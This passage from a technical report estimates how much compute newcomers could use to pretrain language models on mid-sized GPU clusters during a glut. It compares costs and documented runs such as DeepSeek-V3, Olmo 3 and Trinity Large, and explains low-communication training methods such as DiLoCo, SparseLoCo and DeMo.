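The estimate assumes servers of eight H100s, connected internally by NVLink and to each other by InfiniBand, a common cluster network. It also assumes that GPUs never fail, that the model is dense rather than a mixture of experts, and that batch size grows only with the sixth root of total training compute. The batch size assumption matters most, because the limit rises with the square of the batch size. Using a faster growth rate from a later study, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even faster rate gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. Their estimate for mixture-of-experts models is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

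Under the paper's main assumptions, a training run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP can't be finished in three months, however many GPUs the developer adds. Each training step has to pass through all the model's layers in order, and each layer adds a few microseconds of delay that more hardware can't remove.

Newcomers are far below these limits. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take almost 20,000 times the compute of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. At 40% utilization, it would occupy about 6.4 million H100s for three months and cost more than $40 billion at late November's rent of $2.95 an hour. Data movement may eventually slow the largest companies, but it leaves plenty of room for smaller runs in a single well-connected cluster.

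### Frontier clusters in 2026

The largest AI sites now draw about as much power as a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. Epoch AI estimated these figures from evidence such as satellite images and permits. It expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order may differ. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

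In mid-2024 the leading sites had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100 equivalents when complete, at a cost of $58 billion. A training run may use only part of a site's capacity, because the owner may divide that capacity among many jobs and customers.

*Infinite scale* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Fairwater sites connect their chips. NVLink joins 72 GPUs in each rack, so tensor parallelism can spread over 72 chips instead of eight. Ethernet links of 800 Gbps per GPU connect the racks, and a single network can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft built the Atlanta site on two floors to shorten the cables.

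### Training across several sites

Frontier training can span several buildings. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster does, and its engineers keep each model replica inside one building so that only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings. The same arrangement can work over much longer distances if the link is fast enough.

Several companies already train models across more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances are not public. Microsoft states in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it has directly connected its two Fairwater sites, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's announcement, quoted by TechRadar, one of its managers describes several sites working together on "one complex job". The company has good commercial reasons to advertise this, and *Infinite scale* doesn't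 report how much the distance slows a training run.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles. This delay would barely slow a gradient exchange that crosses the link a few times per step. But tensor parallelism would incur the delay at more than 300 points in the example model, adding at least 1.8 seconds for every piece of the batch.

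As bandwidth rises, sending the data takes less time, so the delay from distance matters more. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) makes this point in a simulation of two data centres up to 1,000 kilometres apart. The paper comes from Corning, which makes optical fibre, and compares ordinary fibre with hollow-core fibre, which carries light faster.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run, which would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use spare capacity at an existing gas power plant, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the sites in a ring. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in total and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active.

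Each step would take about 4.8 seconds of computing. To keep delays below 5%, the sites would have to exchange their gradients in under a quarter of a second. A signal can travel the length of the network in only 24 milliseconds, but sending the gradients in time would require links of 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. At that speed, an exchange would take about 220 milliseconds.

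This run exceeds Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit, partly because it assumes much larger batches. Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, used at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step would have to take about 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. The plan therefore depends on whether such large batches train a model efficiently, which nobody has shown in public at this scale.

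Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips. *GeoPipe* (2025), by contrast, calls dedicated links of this kind impractical because they cost too much and make poor use of their bandwidth. The links in Epoch AI's example would indeed carry gradients less than 5% of the time, but a company spending $90 billion on data centres can afford links that are mostly idle.

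Actual spending may also be higher. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. These deals presumably serve much more than one training run, though. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because separate sites need more permits and add more points of failure.

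Smaller buyers would spend a much larger share of their budget on the link, because laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre whatever the size of the clusters it connects. At $25,000 per GPU, two clusters of 1,000 H100s would cost $50 million in total. A new 100-kilometre connection would add more than $5 million, and a 500-kilometre one about $27 million. A glut would lower the price of the GPUs but not the cost of laying fibre.

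Renting capacity on existing fibre would usually make more sense. Kryś and colleagues point to large amounts of unused fibre in the United States, which the biggest cloud companies could use for long-distance training. Two sites training the 70-billion-parameter model would each have to send the other 140 gigabytes per step, which takes 2.8 seconds on a 400 Gbps connection. If they doubled the batch to 8 million tokens, the arithmetic would still take about 4 seconds, and much of the exchange could happen during that time. Two mid-sized clusters could therefore train as one if their owners can rent such a line and agree to run a single job for weeks.

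## What one mid-sized cluster could pretrain

A newcomer who rents or buys a failed neocloud's cluster whole keeps the fast network, and can therefore pretrain a model in the ordinary way. How large that model can be depends on how much arithmetic the cluster can do before the lease or the money runs out:

C = n × F × u × t

where C is the total in FLOP, n is the number of GPUs, F is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, u is utilization and t is the length of the run in seconds. For 1,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization, this gives 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

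The table also covers larger clusters and gives the cost of each run at late November's H100 rent of $2.95 per hour, at half that rent and at a quarter of it. Even a quarter of the rent is above the $0.46 per hour at which an owner would do better to switch the chip off.

| H100s, 90 days | FLOP at 40% utilization | FLOP at 20% | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 | At $1.48 | At $0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
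| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 million | $6.4 million | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| 4,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 million | $25 million | $13 million | $6.4 million |
| 16,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 35 million | $102 million | $51 million | $25 million |

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. At 40% utilization, the three clusters could train dense models with about 160, 320 and 640 billion parameters. Many developers train a smaller model on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. In theory, the 4,000 GPUs could also train a mixture-of-experts model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 on about 20 trillion tokens.

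### Utilization matters as much as rent

The Olmo 3 team reached 41% utilization, but many teams do worse. One example is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, on Nvidia chips with roughly the peak speed of an H100. This implies 32% utilization, but the GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that, with everything set up and overheads included, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Average utilization would then be 21%, so the cluster would do just over half the work it would do at the assumed 40%.

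Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for Chinese companies' pretraining on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower links. They convert arithmetic into money with this formula:

cost = C × p / (F × u × 3,600)

where p is the rent per GPU-hour. At $2.95 per hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.1 million at 40% utilization and $4.1 million at 20%. A newcomer who pays half the usual rent but reaches half the usual utilization saves nothing.

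### What runs of this size have produced

Four documented pretraining runs each used between a third and about twice the 1,000-GPU total. The FLOP figures for all but Apertus come from the rule C = 6ND, counting only active parameters as N for the two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large.

| Model | Chips | Pretraining time | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 54 days | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
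| Apertus 70B (2025) | 4,096 Grace Hopper chips | About 90 days, as estimated for a repeat | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1,024 H100s, at first 512 | 47 days | 5.5 trillion in the main stage | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example of a strong model trained on a modest cluster. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same training would cost $8.2 million at late November's H100 rent, or $2.1 million at a quarter of that rent. The model scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 59.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. DeepSeek considered it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the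 leading closed models of 2024.

Some commentators doubted that DeepSeek could have trained the model so cheaply. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests the claim with general scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model and dataset of roughly this size. This check shows that the reported figures are consistent with each other, but it relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model and cannot rule out that the description is false.

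Olmo 3 took about a third as much arithmetic. Its later reasoning version scored 86.4% on MMLU and 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, according to a summary of Ettinger and colleagues' results. The base model, before any post-training, was less impressive. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that it was in the same range as Qwen 2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released more than a year earlier.

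The Apertus developers trained on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out material whose owners had objected, even if the objection came after the material was collected. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede that fully open models, with public weights, data and code, still trail models with only public weights. For the new version, the Swiss team continued training the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, which taught it to handle images and audio and quadrupled the length of text it can take in. By the 6ND rule, this additional training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to 25 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. The new models beat the old ones on almost every benchmark.

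Trinity Large comes closest to what a newcomer might attempt. Arcee AI, an American start-up with 30 employees, built it with the infrastructure company Prime Intellect and the data company DatologyAI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. An early version with little post-training scored 87.2% on MMLU and 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Arcee later released a reasoning version, which The Decoder describes as an attempt to compete with Claude Opus on tasks that require many steps of tool use.

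The early version of Trinity Large therefore roughly matched DeepSeek-V3, about a year later and with 40% of the arithmetic. But the run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours on B300s, which VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* describes as twice as fast as the previous generation. That is equivalent to about 3.2 million hours on H800s, more than DeepSeek used. Each B300 did less useful arithmetic than an H100 does at 40% utilization. Very sparse models, in which each token uses few of the parameters, are hard to run efficiently, and Arcee was among the first to train at this scale on B300s.

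These models are some way behind the best of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3 matched leading closed models that are now about two years old, and the early Trinity Large did only slightly better on science questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models held the top four places on a widely used capability index in September and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader. A newcomer who repeated one of the four runs would probably get a weaker model than it could download.

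### The distance to the largest runs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about 160 times what 1,000 H100s could do in 90 days at 40% utilization, 40 times what 4,000 could do and 10 times what 16,000 could do. Leading companies can now train larger models than Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the useful speed of the leading data centres at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic used in the table.

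A mid-sized cluster can more easily match the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI says a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is similar in scale to the runs that trained GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, and 16,000 H100s could do more than twice that in 90 days. They would provide 35 million GPU-hours in that time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. At a quarter of late November's rent, an organisation with $25 million could pay for a final run of that size. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

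The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic may stop renting would be an exception if SpaceX rented them out or sold them as one block. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost a third of the Grok 4 estimate. Renting them for that long would cost $540 million at the $5 per chip per hour that SpaceX was asking.

The tenant could also train for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. One reason is that a competitor who waits can start with better chips and methods and still finish first. In nine months, the 50,000 H200s could do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, for $1.6 billion. Some governments and large companies that have never trained a frontier model could afford that, but universities and small firms could not.

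### What the price of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers only the official training run, not earlier research or small experiments on designs and data. Ettinger and colleagues cite it as an example of the single dollar figure that developers often publish. They prefer to report how many days each stage took.

Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's spending on research computing goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. It was 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose spending became public when they listed on the stock market. These estimates have wide error margins, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Morrison and colleagues found a share of 18% for Olmo 3, which is in the same range.

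If a newcomer's final run used 10% to 23% of its computing budget, the 4,000-GPU run would require a total budget of roughly $110 million to $270 million at late November's rent, rather than $25 million. That range is probably too high. The three companies' budgets also paid for research on later models, and a newcomer can copy a published recipe instead of working one out. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

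A copied recipe can still fail on new hardware or at a new size. In Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large, the model at first spread tokens fairly evenly among its experts, but later it sent more and more to some and few to others, and it stopped improving. The engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and made other small changes, but the problem came back. With little time left on the cluster, they made six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts and a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Training then ran smoothly, though nobody knows which changes were necessary. Sirovatka and colleagues also had to deal with faulty GPUs and search for a version of their software that ran well on B300s.

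DeepSeek had tested much of V3's design in an earlier model, and it reported that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. A newcomer with a 90-day lease and one planned run would take a much greater risk. It could lower that risk by training smaller models first, as Arcee did at 6 and 26 billion parameters, but that also takes time and compute.

Producing training text can also take a lot of computing. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity, mostly by having models rewrite web pages in other styles or as questions and answers. If the rewriting model had 8 billion parameters, generating the text alone would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the arithmetic in Trinity Large's pretraining, and chips generate text less efficiently than they pretrain. Morrison and colleagues report that synthetic data for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million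 GPU-hours on an older AMD chip, though these are not comparable with H100 hours. This work suits scattered servers, since each can rewrite its own documents.

Arcee's total spending of $20 million gives some idea of a small programme's full cost. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee says that figure covers compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. VentureBeat instead describes the $20 million, nearly half of the company's funding, as the price of the 33-day run. At late November's B300 rent of $10.85 per hour, the GPU time for Trinity Large's pretraining alone would cost $17.6 million.

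Cheaper chips would not lower engineers' salaries. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on everything else combined. In a glut, a small developer could spend more on staff than on compute. Thirty people paid $200,000 a year each would cost $3 million over six months, almost twice the price of the 1,000-GPU run if GPU rent fell to a quarter of its late November level.

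### How far better methods help

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a cluster of fixed size can train a better model each year. The rate of improvement is hard to estimate because each comparison measures something different.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B and performed as well or better. The models came out only about five months apart, so the ratio cannot be a typical rate of progress. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's choice of a mixture-of-experts design, which was already several years old, over a dense one.

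Training Trinity Large took 2.5 times less arithmetic than training DeepSeek-V3 but saved no chip time, and the 2.5-fold figure leaves out the computing used to generate the synthetic text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a sixfold saving in training tokens for Olmo 3 over comparable models, and treats it as an upper bound on the gain from learning from other models' outputs.

Within months of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) reported that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. Some of its layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention, which compares each token with earlier ones. The reduction may be smaller on other tests or in larger models.

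Mozilla tracks prices instead. The lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold each year. These prices are for inference rather than training, and the drop reflects better chips and fiercer competition as well as better methods.

The next table shows how much the disagreement matters. It gives how many years after Grok 4's training each cluster could first train an equally capable model in 90 days, assuming the compute needed fell by a constant factor each year.

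| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.3 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 4.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 3.2 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

If chip rents fall by three quarters, the same budget buys four times as much compute. If better methods triple efficiency each year, a newcomer with a fixed budget could get the same benefit by waiting 15 months. These methods would therefore soon matter more than the glut, provided newcomers could use them.

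Owners of a mid-sized cluster may not get the full benefit of better training methods. Epoch AI argues that some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, and a competitor who learns of one still needs months to train a new model with it. The leading companies also apply the same improvements to much larger clusters. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year at the end of 2025, so a cluster of fixed size falls further behind the frontier even as its models improve.

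That matters less to someone who wants a particular capability rather than the best model. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a small laboratory trained a model in the class of Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. The training took about 22,500 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 gaming cards and cost less than $5,090. But a newcomer could have downloaded Qwen2-1.5B for free two years earlier. The same pattern holds for larger models. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months between closed models and open-weight ones, while the shortest wait in the table is 1.4 years.

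## How training with little communication works

Owners of separate clusters can train one model together by having each group of chips train alone for a while before the groups combine their results, often in compressed form. This low-communication training avoids most of the traffic that averaging gradients after every step would require. Averaging that often would be too slow. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the 350,000 exchanges would take about 25 years over a 1 Gbps connection.

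### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic form of training, makes one small correction to the parameters per batch. In local SGD, several workers start from the same parameters and take many such steps on their own data. They then replace their parameters with the average and start again. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, local SGD can converge at the same rate as averaging at every step while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. The proof does not cover language models, because their loss is not convex.

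Averaging two networks trained from different starting points usually gives a useless model. In local SGD, the workers return to shared parameters after every round, so they have little time to move apart. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point to similar behaviour in fine-tuning in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* Copies of one pretrained model that train separately tend to stay in the same region of low loss, so their average can still work.

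Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. A group here can be one server or a whole cluster, as long as it has fast links inside. Each round goes as follows:

1. All k groups start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data, and ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
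3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the groups average these differences.
4. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared parameters.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

Δ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The average difference Δ serves the same purpose as the gradient in ordinary training, so researchers call it an outer gradient or pseudo-gradient. It has one number per parameter, as a gradient does, but the groups exchange it only once every H steps. The original experiments mostly used H = 500.

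For the inner steps, DiLoCo uses AdamW, a standard optimizer that keeps two running averages per parameter. Each group keeps its own and never sends them. The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which adds a fading memory of earlier rounds, m:

m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and the momentum β to 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step is plain averaging, as in local SGD.

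The next table works through a first round (m = 0) with two groups and a model that has only two parameters.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Group A after H steps | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Group B after H steps | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Difference for A | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Difference for B | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average difference, Δ | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Result of plain averaging | 0.85 | 0.51 |
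| Result of DiLoCo's outer step | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Both groups lowered the first parameter, and the outer step lowers it by 0.20, which is more than the average difference of 0.15 and about as much as group B's change. The groups moved the second parameter in opposite directions, so their changes nearly cancel. If the average difference for the first parameter were 0.15 again in the next round, the outer step would be 0.28, and after many such rounds it would approach 1.05, seven times the average. Momentum speeds up changes that the groups make round after round and dampens those that keep reversing.

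A larger H saves more traffic, but it also gives the groups more time to drift apart, so more of their changes conflict.

### Spreading out the traffic

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the size of each exchange. Every H steps, each group sends one number for every parameter, all at once, and all the chips wait until the exchange finishes. An owner would need a fast connection for these bursts, but it would be idle the rest of the time.

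*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, the groups exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. They still exchange each fragment every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but the largest burst is only as big as one fragment.

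The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives, a few steps later, the software applies the outer optimizer to the last shared version of the fragment. By then the local version has moved on, so the software blends the two:

new fragment = a × local version + (1 − a) × shared version

With a = 0, the group would discard what it learned about this fragment during the wait, and with a = 1 it would discard the other groups' updates. A value of 0.5 gives both versions equal weight. The blend is a compromise because the shared version is slightly out of date, and longer transfers make it more so.

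Streaming DiLoCo also sends each difference in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. These bits give only the difference's direction and a rough size, such as a quarter, a half or one. The receiving machines add the differences in 32-bit arithmetic to avoid further rounding errors.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, each group would still have to receive about 280 gigabytes per round at 16 bits per number. If a step takes 4 seconds and H is 100, a round lasts 400 seconds, and spreading the transfer over that time requires a steady 5.6 Gbps. Using 4 bits per number for all messages would lower this to 1.4 Gbps. Exchanging gradients at every step would need roughly 550 Gbps.

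Several later methods are designed to allow longer transfers without stale updates. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. Delayed DiLoCo applies the average from the previous round. Eager DiLoCo does the same, but each group replaces its own old contribution to that average with its latest one. The groups then apply slightly different updates, so their copies of the model can diverge.

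LACCO instead keeps two copies of the parameters in each group and trains them in turn. While the differences from one copy are in transit, the group trains the other. Once the differences from both stages have arrived, the main copy's next update combines them. All groups apply the same update, and a transfer can take as long as H training steps without delaying training. The method requires a second set of parameters and optimizer memory, though a group can keep the idle set outside its GPUs.

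### Sending only the largest changes

Most of the numbers in an update are small. Top-k sparsification sends only the k largest and treats the rest as zero. Used alone, it would keep discarding small changes to the same weights, even if those changes went in the same direction for thousands of steps.

Error feedback prevents this loss. Each group stores whatever it has not sent in a buffer and adds it to the next update. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combine error feedback with DiLoCo's long rounds in a method called SparseLoCo. In each round, group i computes:

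buffer: eᵢ ← βeᵢ + (θ − θᵢ)

message: sᵢ = Q(Top-k(eᵢ))

remainder: eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

Q rounds the selected numbers to a few bits, and β, set at 0.95, slowly shrinks leftovers from earlier rounds. Suppose a group can send only one of two numbers, and its differences are 0.06 and 0.04 in every round. In the first round it sends 0.06 and stores 0.04. In the second, the buffer for the smaller difference holds 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.078, which is more than 0.06, so the group sends 0.078.

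The buffer is a fading sum of past updates, much like DiLoCo's momentum. SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum, averages the groups' messages and subtracts α times the average from the parameters. Adding Top-k to DiLoCo without this change worked poorly.

SparseLoCo selects which numbers to send separately within each block of 64 × 64 parameters, keeping 128 of the 4,096 in one tested setting. This spreads the selection over the whole model and reduces the bits needed to record each number's position. It then sorts the selected numbers into four bins, so each value needs only 2 bits. For a model with 512 million parameters, a message takes 17.2 megabytes, compared with about 1,020 at 16 bits per parameter. That is about 8.6 bits for each number sent, so the positions take up more than three times as much space as the values. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter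 model over the internet with the same method.

DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, also uses a buffer but sends a small message at every step. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) presents a version in which each worker adds its new gradient to its own momentum. The worker then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, as image compression does. It sends only the strongest patterns and subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum. The rest stays there for later steps, so the momentum also serves as the error buffer, and no extra memory is needed.

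For a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, DeMo sends 6.9 megabytes per step when it keeps the two strongest patterns per block. Scaled up to 70 billion parameters, that is about 400 megabytes. A 1 Gbps connection would take 3.3 seconds to send it, nearly as long as the arithmetic for the step. DeMo would therefore suit sites with fairly good links better than offices with ordinary ones.

### The 70-billion-parameter run again

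Suppose the same 1,024 H100s form 64 groups of two servers each, because one server does not have enough memory for the model and the other data that training has to hold. The groups exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, and compress them 100-fold. Each group now receives 2.8 gigabytes per exchange instead of 280, and there are 3,500 exchanges. The computation still takes about 17 days in total, or 400 seconds between exchanges.

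| Connection of each group | Total exchange time, every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, with 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 250 years | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| 1 Gbps | About 25 years | 3 months | 22 hours |

At 1 Gbps, one compressed exchange takes 22 seconds, so the chips would be idle only about 5% of the time even if they stopped to wait for it. At 100 Mbps, it takes under four minutes, which still fits within the next round of training if the method lets training continue during the exchange. This calculation assumes that the run needs no extra steps to reach the same quality.

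The last column also assumes that the groups can add up compressed messages on the way, so the traffic per group hardly grows with the number of groups. Sparse messages are harder to combine because each group selects different numbers. With SparseLoCo and DeMo, each group can collect all the other groups' messages separately. With 64 groups, each would receive 63 messages of 1.4 gigabytes, or 88 gigabytes per round, which takes almost 12 minutes at 1 Gbps. With eight groups of 16 servers, each would receive less than 10 gigabytes, in 78 seconds. Sparsification therefore works best with a few mid-sized clusters. A central server could collect the messages instead, but it would need a much faster connection, and the sum it sends back would be larger than any one message.

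### Slow and failed groups

All groups in DiLoCo take the same number of steps before they exchange updates, so a slow group holds up the rest. If a message is lost, its sender can continue from its own parameters until the next round, but this doesn't help when a group has older chips and is always late.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, removes the need to wait. It calls the groups learners and puts a separate program, the synchronizer, between them. Each learner trains continuously and regularly reports how many steps and tokens it has processed. The synchronizer holds the shared parameters. On a fixed schedule, it collects the learners' versions of one fragment of the model, merges them, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. Each learner replaces its version when the new one arrives.

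The synchronizer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, before it can proceed. The experiments usually set the quorum at one, so a single working learner could keep the run going. But if the synchronizer always proceeded with the first learner to report, it would seldom combine anybody's work. It therefore waits a little longer for others, during a grace window that fits within the time available:

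slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

Here τ is the number of training steps that may pass before the new fragment has to arrive. If τ is 2 and a step takes 4 seconds, the fragment has to arrive within 8 seconds. If the quorum forms after 1 second and synchronizing takes 3, that leaves 4 seconds of slack. With a safety margin of one quarter, the grace window could last up to 3 seconds. The synchronizer leaves out any participant that is later than that, and all participants keep training throughout.

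Learners that have done more work get more weight in the merge:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24, counting tokens in millions. One that processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps gets a weight of 12. One that took 24 steps to process 12 million tokens, perhaps because some of its chips failed and left it with smaller batches, gets a weight of only 6. Its weight is lower because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

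When a failed learner returns, it copies the current state from a healthy one. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, because it only averages and updates numbers. But it must remain available to all learners, so the design probably suits one operator with several sites better than a loose community of owners.

### Averaging in pairs and merging with less conflict

In each round of gossip averaging, the groups form random pairs and each pair averages its parameters, which avoids both the central server and the exchange among all groups. A broken connection affects only one pair. If four groups hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, pairing neighbours gives 2, 2, 6 and 6. Pairing each 2 with a 6 in the next round gives 4 everywhere, the exact average. Random pairing usually doesn't reach the average this quickly, but with many groups one round still cuts the expected squared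 distance from it by about half.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the averaging into two parts. The first averages the parameters from the end of the last round while the groups are already training in the next one. The second averages the groups' newest differences, and the groups have to wait for it. A group might exchange its newest differences with only one partner, or skip the second part and never wait.

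The paper shows in a simplified model how far apart the groups can get. The limit is proportional to

F = 1 + r₂ / (1 − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the squared disagreement that remain after the first and second averaging. A value of 0 means complete averaging and 1 means none. If all groups take part in the first averaging and skip the second, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so F is 2. In ordinary DiLoCo, F is 1. Never waiting thus doubles the limit on the squared disagreement, whatever the number of groups. If r₁ approaches 1 while the second averaging remains incomplete, the limit grows without bound.

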